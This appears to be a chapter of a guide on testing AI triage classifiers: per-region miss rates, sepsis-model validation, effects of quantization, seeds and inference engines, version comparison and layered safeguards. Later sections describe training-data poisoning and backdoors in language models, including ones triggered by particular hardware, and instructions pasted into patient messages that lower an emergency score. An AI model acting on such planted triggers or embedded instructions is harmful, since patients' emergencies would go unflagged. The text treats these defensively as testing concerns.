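*Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025), the company's public announcement of that paper, reports that the median error of the first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years. Half of the estimates were therefore off by less than 0.25, but the median doesn't show how wrong the others were. The first estimate in Turkey was off by 3.3, and a single error that large hardly affects the median because the system was detecting an average of 312 earthquakes a month (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025, *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android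 phones*). The announcement also says that 85% of 1.5 million survey respondents found their alerts very helpful, but the survey is built into the alerts, so people who never received one couldn't answer it.

Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes* describes the repairs. The system now updates its magnitude estimates for 30 seconds instead of 10 and is more selective about phones with noisy sensors. The quieter alert no longer makes phones vibrate, because the vibration disturbed their measurements. When Google replayed the 2023 earthquake through the new version, the estimate started at 4.6 and reached 7.4 after 24 seconds, and 10 million phones would have received the loud alert. By then the damaging waves would have travelled nearly 50 miles, so the higher estimate would still have given people close to the epicentre little or no warning.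 The replay is also weak evidence because Google tested the repairs on the earthquake that had prompted them.

Two earthquakes, of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5, struck Venezuela 39 seconds apart in June 2026, giving the alerts a new test. The alerts reached 11.4 million people, nearly 1.4 million of them with the loud version, according to Google's figures in The Next Web's *Google earthquake alerts warned 11.4M before Venezuela's quakes* (2026). This is clearly a great improvement on 469, but the miss rate remains unknown without a count of the people who should have received the loud alert. In Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026), Mostafa Mousavi, a Google researcher who works on the system, acknowledges that the survey reaches only people who got an alert. He considers the hundreds of videos on social media some of the most robust evidence that the system worked, but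 people are less likely to post a video of a phone that stayed silent.

### Choosing the regions before looking at the results

A region here means any group of people the service covers for whom the classifier might work differently. It could be the residents of a group of islands, everyone who writes Hindi in Latin letters, or the patients of clinics that use a different message form. If the classifier listens to phone calls, people who share an accent also count as a region. The service can list its regions using what it already knows about languages, ages, common illnesses and equipment. It should also consider how far people live from a hospital, because a missed emergency is more likely to be fatal where the ambulance takes an hour.

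The list of regions belongs in the same record as the pass mark, because boundaries drawn after the test can hide a bad region. For example, if the islands and the city are combined into one region, the classifier catches 504 of the 550 emergencies there, or 92%.

Searching the results for bad regions can also flag regions where the classifier is no worse than elsewhere. Suppose it misses 2% of emergencies everywhere, and an analyst splits the test set into 40 groups of 25 emergencies. Three or four of the groups will probably show a miss rate of 8% or more by chance. A suspicious group is still worth retesting with new emergencies of the same kind.

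The list can't be too long either, since every region on it needs its own test.

### How many emergencies each region needs

The service could set a limit of 5% for any single region while still requiring the total to stay below 2.5%. The higher limit is a concession to the small regions, and islanders may reasonably ask why they should accept twice the risk.

For a single region, a 5% limit at 95% confidence takes the 59 emergencies without a miss calculated earlier. With five regions, there are five chances of a mistake. If the classifier missed 5% of emergencies in all of them, at least one region would pass about 22% of the time. To be 95% confident in all five results together, the service can test each region at 99% confidence, since five risks of 1% add up to at most 5%:

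n = ln(0.01) / ln(0.95) = 89.8

Each region therefore needs 90 emergencies without a miss if the service switches regions on one by one as they pass. If the service launches in all five or in none, 59 per region are enough, because a launch can include a bad region only if that region has itself gone through 59 emergencies without a miss.

A classifier that misses only 1% of emergencies in every region has a 40% chance of catching all 90 in one region, but a 1% chance of doing so in all five. A fairer test allows up to five misses among 259 emergencies. It gives the same 99% confidence in each region, and this classifier passes in all five 78% of the time. If clinicians label every message that arrives, collecting the emergencies takes this many days:

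| Region | 59, no misses | 90, no misses | 259, up to five misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| Suburbs | 7 | 11 | 31 |
| Farmland | 15 | 23 | 65 |
| Mountains | 22 | 34 | 97 |
| Islands | 35 | 54 | 155 |

A very high miss rate can be detected much sooner. The islands had 21 misses among 50 emergencies, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 28% to 57% for the miss rate, so one month of data is enough to rule out automatic replies there.

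### Pooled estimates

When a region has only a few labelled emergencies, statisticians often combine its results with those of the other regions. A simple version is

estimated miss rate = (misses in the region + k · m) / (emergencies in the region + k)

where m is the miss rate across all regions and k is the number of emergencies that the overall figure counts for. Suppose the islands' sample contained just five emergencies, all caught. The raw miss rate would be 0%, which nobody should believe. With m = 10% and k = 100, the estimate is 10 / 105, or 9.5%, which is a more sensible guess if the islands resemble everywhere else.

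The regions are not alike, so the same formula gives a misleading estimate. For the islands' full month, with 21 misses among 50, it gives 31 / 150, or 21%, which is half the observed rate. The result depends heavily on k, which analysts should estimate from how much the regions differ. The differences in the first table suggest a k of about 6, which gives an estimate of 39% for the islands. But five regions provide little data for estimating k, and when every region has few observations, the regions may look more alike than they are.

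A pooled accuracy figure may be a poor guide to how a model performs in a particular place, and the original Epic Sepsis Model is an example. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released this proprietary model in 2018 to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers published one of several outside validations that found the model poor at predicting which patients would develop sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three such studies, with about 923,000 cases, and reports an AUROC of 0.65, compared with Epic's own figures of 0.76 to 0.83.

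The pooled 0.65 has a confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70, but this interval describes the average across hospitals, not what the next hospital should expect. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports individual results from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The meta-analysis estimates that chance can't explain 99.7% of the variation. That share is so high partly because the samples are very large, which leaves little room for chance.

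Pooled estimates are useful for planning, such as deciding where to label more messages. They shouldn't determine whether a region passes, because a region could then pass based on emergencies that happened elsewhere.

### Separate thresholds and local retraining

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can fine-tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. To compare them, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each:

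| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alarms that are correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, but the sites still differed after local retraining. Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would get many more false alarms if it used Michigan's threshold of 14. Wong and colleagues suggest that the mix of cases explains part of the difference. The model seems to be better at recognising infections that patients already have when they arrive than those that develop in hospital, and only 39% of Michigan's sepsis cases began in the emergency department,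 compared with 72% of Emory's. Every site had retrained the model, so the study can't show how much the retraining helped.

The last row matters as much as the thresholds. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. Unusable answers should count as misses, and if these patients are counted that way, the model caught about 42% of cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. The results differ because one hospital draws and tests blood faster than the other, and retraining the model would not change that.

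Lowering the threshold on the islands is the cheaper remedy for the health service. It works if the classifier ranks island messages well but scores them all too low. It doesn't help much if the classifier handles the dialect badly, because the scores of emergencies then overlap with those of harmless messages. At an AUROC of 0.87, the service would have to flag 64% of harmless messages to miss no more than 2.5% of emergencies, according to the earlier formula. If the islands send 5,000 messages a month, that is about 3,200 false alarms, so many that the nurses might as well read every message.

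Retraining on island messages can teach the classifier the dialect, but it requires many labelled examples from the region that has the fewest. Training on island messages alone may also make the classifier worse at some tasks. In *Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts*, training only on the same type of disaster helped models detect impacts but made them worse at finding the places affected, partly because there were fewer examples to learn from. Adding the island messages to the common training data avoids this problem, but the service must then check that accuracy hasn't fallen in the other regions.

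Another approach is to train a single model to work in every region's conditions, but the National Academies warn that such a model may be extremely conservative and perform poorly as a result. For the health service, this would probably mean far more false alarms in the city. Whichever remedy the service chooses, it needs to test the changed classifier again.

### Regions without enough data

Under the service's rule, the classifier may send automatic replies only in regions where it has passed a test on that region's own emergencies. Everywhere else, nurses keep reading every message, and the classifier runs without anyone seeing its scores, so it affects no patients. The nurses' reading also helps build the region's test set. On the islands this takes little time, since reading 5,000 messages at five minutes each takes about 420 of the 8,300 hours a month that the whole service would need.

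The software also has to identify which region a message belongs to. An islander may write from the city in island dialect, and a tourist on the islands may write in a language the classifier hasn't been tested on. A message that fits no region should go to a nurse, and so should one that fits more than one, unless the classifier has passed in all of them.

Google follows a different rule for its earthquake alerts and does not wait for each region to pass a local test. Kerns (2026), in *Android's Earthquake Alerts System is getting smarter*, reported in October that the system had expanded from 98 countries and regions to more than 200. Waiting for local tests would be impractical, because a country may go decades without a large earthquake. Many also have no existing warnings, as was the case in Venezuela, so even an unreliable alert can be an improvement. False alarms remain a drawback,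 and Google had to apologise for one in Brazil in February 2025 (*How some Venezuelans' smartphones warned of quake*, The Star, 2026).

Google describes its alerts as a supplement to national systems. Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, wondered in the BBC's article whether some places would decide not to build their own systems because Google had one. The health service would be doing something similar if it took nurses away from a region before the classifier had passed there. A region with five emergencies a month would need a year and a half to collect 90, and may have to keep its nurses permanently.

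## Testing the exact version that will run, and unusual inputs

Services often run a different version of a classifier from the one the developer tested. Suppose the health service's developer fine-tunes the model at 16 bits and measures its miss rate on a large graphics card. The service's server has less memory, so an engineer compresses the weights to 4 bits and loads them into faster software, and a colleague tidies up the wording of the prompt. Each of these steps changes some of the model's answers, so the developer has measured the miss rate of a version that will never handle a patient's message.

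The version tested must be the exact combination of weights, compression, prompt, threshold, software and hardware that will run. Because 471 labelled emergencies are expensive to collect, they should be used only to test that version.

### Same accuracy, different answers

Developers usually justify compression by showing that accuracy hardly changes. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared six quantization schemes with the original 16-bit model on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by at most 2%, but typically at least 5% of answers, and up to 13.6%, switched between right and wrong. Only one scheme, which stored the weights at 8 bits, left almost all answers unchanged.

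Dutta and colleagues explain why the gains cancel out the losses by the margin between the model's first and second choices. Rounding the weights adds a little noise to every answer, which is enough to swap two nearly tied choices, and near-ties are more common among wrong answers. On a four-option knowledge test, one 4-bit scheme changed 5% of a large Llama model's right answers and 13% of its wrong ones. The model had more right answers to lose, but a smaller share of them changed, so the gains and losses were roughly equal.

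This balance is unreliable for a good emergency classifier, because it has few misses for compression to correct. Suppose the classifier catches 990 of 1,000 emergencies, and compression changes 2% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. It then misses 20 emergencies it used to catch and catches 2 it used to miss, so its misses rise from 10 to 28, over the service's limit of 25.

In an extreme case from *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026), a Vicuna model scored 52% on a set of two-option questions both before and after compression to about 6 bits, but it got only 29.4% of the questions right both times. After compression, it got 22.6% of the questions newly wrong and another 22.6% newly right. The model was close to guessing on this task, and two independent guessers with the same score would both be right on 27% of the questions, so the result mainly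 shows that an average can stay the same while many individual answers change.

In the same study, a Mistral model's score on science questions fell from 81% to 71% at 8 bits and stayed at 71% at 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits should do much less damage than rounding to 4, so something else probably changed along with the precision, perhaps the scoring software.

For medical questions, quantizing a model to 8 bits looks fairly safe, but the effect of 4 bits depends on the model. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) tested five open models of 7 to 8 billion weights on multiple-choice questions. At 8 bits, none lost more than 1.9% of its original score. At 4 bits, the medical model Meditron lost nothing on the two medical exams, while BioMistral, another medical model, fell from 21.3% correct to 17.1% on one of them, a relative loss of 19.7%. Both of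 BioMistral's scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it may have had more trouble with the answer format than with the medicine.

Twagirayezu and Mitra's most worrying result is that a Qwen model's score on conversations that called for an emergency referral fell by 27% at 4 bits, compared with 3% on the whole benchmark. But there were only 19 such conversations, and the model graded its own answers, so the researchers seem right to treat the result as a reason for a larger test.

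The label "4-bit" also doesn't fully describe a model file. GPTQ, the method used in this study, runs sample texts through the model and rounds the weights so that the outputs on those texts change as little as possible. With 128 samples from Wikipedia, the 4-bit version of the medical model Med42 answered 57% of US medical licensing questions correctly. Samples from the training set of those same questions would be expected to help, but with 128 of them the model answered only 27% correctly.

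A compression method that keeps one model safe may make another less safe. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, measured how often compressed models responded safely to harmful requests. The 4-bit method QUIK kept a Llama model as safe as the original, at 93%, but it was the worst of three such methods for a Mistral model, which fell from 85% to 76%. Refusing harmful requests is a different task from triage, so these figures don't estimate the service's miss rate, but they are a reason for it to test its own compressed file instead of relying on a method's reputation.

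### Scores that move under a fixed threshold

Counting flipped answers can still miss the change that matters most to the service, because its classifier raises an alarm at a score of about 0.01, far below the point where "emergency" becomes the more likely label. Suppose compression lowers z₁ − z₂, the model's number for "emergency" minus its number for "harmless", by 0.5. A message that scored 0.015 now scores 0.0092 and no longer raises an alarm. A benchmark that takes the more likely label as the answer would record "harmless" both times and report no flip.

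Compression does move scores in this way. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which a 4-bit method lowered models' confidence in the correct labels, mostly on texts where they had already been unsure. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) also reports shifts in confidence that accuracy doesn't capture. But *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that average confidence barely changed for most models, although a 4-bit Mistral model lost 10% on one task. An average over all messages offers little reassurance here, because the service depends on the few emergencies that score close to 0.01.

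Fine-tuning also shifts a model's confidence scores. In *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), researchers trained models for ten passes through the data and checked the scores after each pass. A measure of how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, where 1 is ideal, fell by as much as 0.29 from one pass to the next.

The fix takes little extra work if the service does the steps in the right order. It should finish training and compression first, then use the July and August messages to choose the threshold from the final version's scores, and run the test last.

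### Two training runs from one recipe

Two training runs with the same data and settings produce different models if their random seeds differ. The seed is a number that determines the order in which the model sees the examples and the starting values of any added weights. Zhang and colleagues trained each of their triage models with five seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points with LoRA, 1.6 to 3.5 with full fine-tuning, and as high as 6.3 with prefix tuning, which trains a few added inputs and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

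That spread is as large as many of the differences people care about. One fully fine-tuned Qwen model beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 2.9 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3.3, so perhaps one run in five would have scored below Claude. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the number of level-1 patients recognised varied between seeds, which would be more useful to a hospital.

An eye-care study from August does give such a figure. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-as-Oracle*, fine-tuned an open model with 9 billion weights to question callers about their eyes and assign one of three urgency levels. They trained it twice with the same recipe and different seeds:

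| | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference, 201 cases | 74.1% | 73.1% |
| Emergencies recognised, out of 42 | 29 | 33 |
| Emergencies missed | 13 | 9 |

The model with lower overall agreement missed fewer emergencies. With 42 emergencies, the difference could be due to chance, but a service that tested one of these models and installed the other would have recorded the wrong miss rate.

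Two fine-tuning runs with the same accuracy make different mistakes. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older open language model, with five random seeds on 13 tasks. On one set of yes-or-no questions, its accuracy was about 85% every time, but two runs gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions on average. Agreement was much lower on some other tasks.

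Further training can also make a model worse at things it used to do well. Twagirayezu and Mitra tried to repair their 4-bit models by fine-tuning them on 1,000 licensing exam questions. Llama's score on a different medical exam rose from 16% to 36%, but Med42's score on new questions from the same licensing exam fell from 57% to 45%. Wang and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they added 236 cases based on the guidelines. The model recognised up to 83% of emergencies early in training, but its overall accuracy dropped to 64% and it rated 27% of cases too urgent.

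If the health service retrains its classifier to recognise carbon monoxide poisoning, it can't assume the new version still recognises strokes. The service needs test cases for what the old version already did, including the languages and regions in which it passed.

### Prompts, software and hardware

Most open models that answer questions are designed for input in a particular layout, called a chat template, with markers that show where the user's text starts and ends. It is easy to leave the template out or use another model's by mistake, because the model still produces an answer. In *CaLLM* (2026), a Gemma model averaged 0.31 on one group of tasks with a general-purpose template and 0.21 with its own, while the two templates tied on a second group. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that applying the models' own templates lowered accuracy on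 all six models tested. But in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026), models without their template more often wrote explanations or malformed text when asked for only a label, even where their accuracy was similar. No template is best everywhere, so the service should use the same one for fine-tuning, testing and live messages.

Small changes in a prompt's wording also affect results, and the effect varies from message to message. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that 54% of the variation in a model's results on individual examples came from the interaction between the phrasing and the example. A new prompt that does better on average may therefore do worse on some kinds of messages, such as those about children.

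The software that runs the model, known as the inference engine, can have a bigger effect than compression. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same weights in five popular engines and a reference program, using the same prompts and hardware, with random word choice switched off. One 7-billion-weight model solved 78.5% of a set of maths problems in the reference program and 61.9% in an engine called Ollama. The two gave different answers to 27% of the problems.

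Pape and colleagues traced much of this gap to two default settings. Ollama added an extra start marker to the prompt, even when set to leave the prompt unchanged, and it penalised words that the model had already used. Tested separately, removing the marker raised the score by 7 points and switching off the penalty raised it by 12. Such a penalty could be harmful in a triage model that has to answer "emergency" when its instructions contain that word.

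The 16.6-point gap overstates the risk for most classifiers. That model generates long chains of reasoning, where one changed word early on can alter everything after it, while a classifier that outputs a single score has no such chain. A smaller Qwen model without long reasoning varied by only 0.4 points on the same problems, but by 4 points on a set of 198 science questions. Pape and colleagues also found that small numerical differences remained after they corrected the defaults.

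Those differences come from rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and engines and graphics cards use whichever order runs fastest. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how outputs varied with the type and number of graphics cards, though the final answer often stayed the same even when a word changed. According to *Vosti* (2026), two common engines can also give a different output for a message depending on which other messages they process at the same time. A message that scores 0.0101 when the service is quiet could then score 0.0099 when it is busy. The service should run its test twice at a realistic load.

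Running the same test twice on the same version shows how much its verdicts vary. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), the commercial model Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in one run and 8 in the next. It gave the same verdict on only 11 of the items, even though the totals were close.

### Comparing two versions on the same cases

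Once the service has an approved version, any replacement should run on the same labelled cases, so that the service can compare the two case by case. Take 2,000 emergencies, two months' worth, and suppose the results are:

| | New version catches | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version catches** | 1,940 | 20 lost | 1,960 |
| **Old version misses** | 20 gained | 20 | 40 |
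| **Total** | 1,960 | 40 | 2,000 |

Both versions miss 2% of emergencies, but the new version misses 20 people whom the old one would have found. If their results on harmless messages are also the same, accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are all unchanged despite these new misses.

McNemar's test checks whether the losses and gains are more lopsided than chance would explain. It ignores the cases that both versions caught or both missed. As *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, sets out, if the versions are equally good, each remaining case is a fair coin toss between "lost" and "gained". With b losses, c gains, d = b + c, and more losses than gains, the exact two-sided probability of a split at least this uneven is

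p = 2 · [C(d, b) + C(d, b + 1) + … + C(d, d)] / 2^d

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of d. For 15 losses and 5 gains, p is 0.04, so most analysts would conclude that the new version is worse. For 14 and 6 it is 0.12, and for 20 and 20 it is 1.

A large p doesn't show that the new version is as good. The two eye-care models differed by 4 emergencies out of 42, and even if the second model gained 4 and lost none, p would be 0.125. Wang and colleagues put the general point in four words: "Nonsignificance is not equivalence." To show that a version is no worse, the service has to decide in advance how much worse it would tolerate, then check that the data rule out anything beyond that. With N emergencies, an approximate 95% upper limit on the increase in the miss rate is

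(b − c)/N + 1.645 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

For 20 losses and 20 gains among 2,000 emergencies, this is 0.5 percentage points, or five more misses a month. For 14 losses and 6 gains, it is about 0.8 points, or eight more misses a month. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses a tolerance of 2 points for accuracy. That is reasonable for an exam but would be far too generous for the health service, because a 2-point drop in sensitivity would double a miss rate of 2%.

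The statistics count all 20 lost emergencies equally, so a clinician should read the cases. The service may decide that the trade-off is fair if they have nothing in common, but it should reject the version if 15 of them are strokes, whatever the value of p. Some developers cap the number of negative flips, which are cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a method that trains the new model with this cap as a constraint and allows a cap of zero. For the health service, a cap of zero makes sense for a short list of textbook emergencies. Applied to all 2,000, it would probably block every update, including those that save lives on balance.

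The new version also has to meet the absolute limit of 2.5%. Otherwise, five updates in a row could each add a tolerable 0.4 points and together double the miss rate.

### Fixing the version

A file name doesn't reliably identify a model, because anyone can replace the file and keep the name. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, and changing a single bit of the file changes the string. The service can record the hash of every file it tested and have the server check its files against those hashes each time it starts. If one doesn't match, the classifier stays off and nurses read the messages.

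Pape and colleagues recommend recording the engine and its version, the exact model file and precision, the hardware, the settings for choosing words, the template handling and any speed optimisations. The service should also record the threshold, the random seed and the sample texts used for compression. It can pack most of the software into a container, a single file that holds a program and everything it needs to run, and hash the container too.

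Hashes can't confirm that the parts behave the same way on a new machine. To check this, the service can keep a few hundred messages with their recorded scores, many of them close to the threshold, and score the messages again after every installation. If the scores differ by more than the version's own run-to-run noise, something has changed.

Developers need to keep a safe copy of the weights themselves. Wang and colleagues no longer had the original weights of their eye-care model when they re-evaluated it. They had kept the settings, and a SHA-256 hash confirmed that the training data were intact, but retraining gave them a different model.

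They also found that some of their earlier tests hadn't measured the model. The software around it could read the hidden facts of each case, and it silently overwrote the model's verdict whenever its own differed. In one archived test, it overwrote 31 of the untuned model's verdicts and 18 of the fine-tuned model's, and the originals were lost. A service should log the model's raw output as well as the final decision, and the version record should include every rule that can make the two differ.

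### Where the weights and examples came from

A matching hash proves that a download is the file the publisher released, if the service got the hash from a source it trusts. A digital signature can also show who released it. Neither shows how the publisher made the file. The service can read the licence and the publisher's description, identify the base model that a fine-tuned model started from, and look for independent tests. It usually can't check the base model's training text.

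A team that has the fine-tuning examples can record who wrote each one, where it came from, who labelled it and who changed it later. Checking the examples is useful even if no attacker has tampered with them. Wang and colleagues audited their own synthetic training conversations and found 491 whose urgency level contradicted the symptoms and 91 with inconsistent labels. In an earlier batch, about 19% of the written reasons cited findings that the caller had never mentioned. The machine-written examples behind ajvikram's triage model could have similar faults.

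Someone could also tamper with the data on purpose, which is known as poisoning. Poisoned examples can make a model worse in general, which a test on real messages has a good chance of revealing. They can also plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains some rare feature chosen by the attacker. A good test score is almost no evidence against a backdoor, because if none of the 471 test emergencies contains the feature, the classifier can catch them all and still miss every emergency that contains it. Random sampling doesn't help, since the attacker can choose a feature that never occurs in ordinary traffic.

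Pape and colleagues cite security research on backdoors that activate only on certain hardware or software, so a model could pass its tests in the laboratory and misbehave on the server. This is another reason to test on the machine that will run the classifier, though passing there still leaves other features untested.

In a health service, the same fault is probably more likely to arise by accident. Suppose a care home sends a standard message for every fall, and its staff always phone for an ambulance themselves when one is needed. The nurses close all the messages without action, and the developer labels messages closed this way as harmless. The classifier learns that the care home's standard wording means no emergency, so it will label a serious fall harmless even when nobody has phoned for an ambulance.

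In practice the service can reduce the risk but not eliminate it. It can start from a widely used base model, get it directly from the original developer, restrict who may edit the training examples and keep a hash of the approved set. Protection against the remaining risk has to come from parts of the system that don't rely on this model.

### Tests for unusual inputs

A random sample of messages contains few of the strange ones, so the service also needs a set that testers write or select because it is difficult. They should decide the required result for each message before running it:

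| Kind of input | Example | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The form arrives with no age, and the only text is "is this normal" | A nurse reads it |
| Misspellings | "dad colapsed hes awak now but talkin funy" | Alarm |
| Mixed languages | A report of chest pain that is half in English and half in Hindi | Alarm |
| Symptoms played down | "Probably nothing, but my left arm has been numb since breakfast" | Alarm |
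| Instructions in the message | A description of a seizure above a pasted footer that reads "Automated notice, no action required" | Alarm |
| Malformed output | The model returns a paragraph of advice where the software expects a label | A nurse reads the message |

The easiest way to build such a set is to take messages the classifier already flags and change one thing at a time. If it flags "chest pain and sweating" but not "chets pain and swetting", the misspelling caused the miss. Sadrieh describes PromptBench, a benchmark that imitates users' errors at the level of characters, words and sentences. *IRTIQA* (2026) offers a useful design for testing mixed languages. It presents the same items in English, in Urdu and in a mixture of the two, then compares the results in pairs with McNemar's test.

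Some changes to a message should change the model's answer. Wang and colleagues wrote pairs of training conversations that differ in one decisive fact and therefore in urgency. Testers can do the same with "I banged my head and have a small bump" and the same message plus "I take blood thinners". A classifier that gives both the same score isn't accounting for the blood thinners, which make a head injury more urgent.

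Missing information is a harder problem for a classifier that reads one message than for a system that can ask questions. One caller in the eye-care study complained of spots in his vision after a gas bubble in his eye had gone. The untuned model didn't ask about recent surgery and rated the case urgent. When the fine-tuned model asked, the caller said he had had a procedure for a detached retina within the past six weeks, and the model correctly rated the case an emergency. The health service's classifier can't ask questions, so a message too short to judge has to go to a nurse.

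Instructions inside a patient's message are a risk because a language model reads them together with its own instructions, with no firm barrier between the two. Taking a score from the model instead of free text limits what it can output, but a sentence such as "no action required" in the message can still lower the score. This can happen without malice, since people forward emails with footers and paste in advice from other services.

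Malformed output may be more common than a developer expects. After a further round of training that rewarded correct verdicts, Wang and colleagues found that their eye-care model ended 80 of 201 conversations without giving a verdict. The software that overwrote verdicts had completely hidden this failure. A classifier that reads a score avoids this problem because it always returns a number. That number can hide faulty input, though, so testers should include empty messages and long messages that the software cuts off before a last line such as "he's stopped breathing".

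The results of such a set can't be used to estimate the miss rate. If the classifier misses 30 of 200 difficult emergencies, that 15% depends on how many misspelled messages the testers wrote and how badly they spelled them. A more inventive team might have reached 40%. Weighting can't correct for this as it did for the enriched sample, because messages the testers made up had no known chance of selection. The rule of three doesn't apply to a perfect score either, because 50 misspelled versions of one heart attack message are closer to a single case than to 50 independent ones.

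The service needs real messages to measure how much a weakness matters. If a random sample shows that 3% of emergencies mix two languages, that is 30 a month. If the classifier misses a fifth of a separate random sample of such emergencies, it misses about six people a month, nearly a quarter of the limit. Failures of the surrounding software don't need an estimate. If a malformed output triggers an automatic reply even once, an engineer can find the cause and fix it before launch. Misses caused by played-down symptoms are harder to fix, because some people who write "probably nothing" are having a heart attack and most are not, and the text alone may not be enough to tell them apart.

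## Designing the system so that a miss is caught

The classifier will miss some emergencies however well the service tests it, so the service also has to plan what happens to a patient after a miss. The system can still be acceptable if something else finds those patients in time. TR 5469, the technical report on AI in safety systems, suggests three patterns for this, which Flehmig and colleagues summarise as adding a backup that doesn't use AI, limiting what the AI is allowed to do, and combining several models.

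### A classifier that can only raise urgency

The service can let the classifier move a message up the queue but not move it down or close it. Nurses still read every message. If a patient ticks "this is an emergency" on the form, or a nurse has already marked the message urgent, a low score changes nothing. With this design, nurses can catch the classifier's misses as long as they reach every message in time.

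A missed emergency then keeps almost the same place in the queue that it would have had without the classifier. It loses a little because flagged messages go ahead of it. When nurses are busy nearly all the time, the wait for an unflagged message is roughly

W / (1 − f)

where W is the wait if nurses read messages in order of arrival, and f is the share of their time that flagged messages take up. With 5,850 of 100,000 messages flagged, a wait of 60 minutes becomes 64. At the lower threshold, with 15,830 flagged, it becomes 71. So a lower threshold reduces the number of misses but makes each remaining one slightly worse. A simple timer that moves any message to the top after 45 minutes would limit the damage.

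This design gets help to flagged patients sooner, but it saves none of the 8,300 hours a month spent reading every message.

### Fixed rules beside the model

If the service wants automatic replies, it can add written rules for known danger signs. A message that contains "not breathing" or "unconscious" raises an alarm whatever score the classifier gives it. A clinician can read these rules, and retraining or compressing the model doesn't change them, so the rule for "seizure" still works if an update makes the classifier worse at recognising seizures.

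Rules work poorly when patients choose their own words. In the enriched sample described earlier, alarm words appeared in 10,000 of the month's messages and in about 800 of its 998 emergencies. The classifier missed an estimated 44 emergencies, only 8 of which contained an alarm word. A rule that flagged every alarm word would cut the misses from 44 to 36 but send dispatchers up to 9,200 more false alarms. A short list of signs that nearly always mean an emergency would cause far fewer false alarms, and would be useful mainly as protection against a bad update.

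The word rule on its own misses about 20% of emergencies. Together, the rule and the classifier miss 36 emergencies a month, because messages without alarm words are hard for both. If their misses were independent, they would miss about 9 a month.

### Two detectors that share misses

The chance that two detectors both miss an emergency is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

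If each misses 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both miss the same case 10% × 10%, or 1%, of the time. If the second also misses half of the cases the first one misses, that rises to 10% × 50%, or 5%. The health service would then have 50 misses a month, still twice its limit, instead of 10.

Letting either detector raise the alarm also adds false alarms. Two independent detectors that each flag 5% of harmless messages together flag 9.75%, or about 9,650 false alarms a month. Lowering the single classifier's threshold gave 20 misses and 14,850 false alarms, so a second detector is worth adding only if it does better than lowering the threshold.

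Models tuned from the same base tend to share errors because they start with the same gaps, and fine-tuning changes only part of what they have learned. Models tuned on the same examples also learn the same labelling mistakes. If nurses overlooked certain strokes when they labelled the data, every model trained on those labels learns to overlook them.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. They used five small open models with two prompts each, and found that the ten resulting judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. For two detectors that each miss a share p of emergencies and whose errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss is p² + ρ · p(1 − p). The table applies this formula to some of their correlations, with p = 10%:

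| Pair of models | Correlation of errors | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 1.0% |
| A leading commercial model and a small open one | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Two different small open models | 0.24 | 3.2% |
| The same open model, trained twice with different seeds | 0.36–0.39 | 4.2–4.5% |
| Two of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 6.0% |

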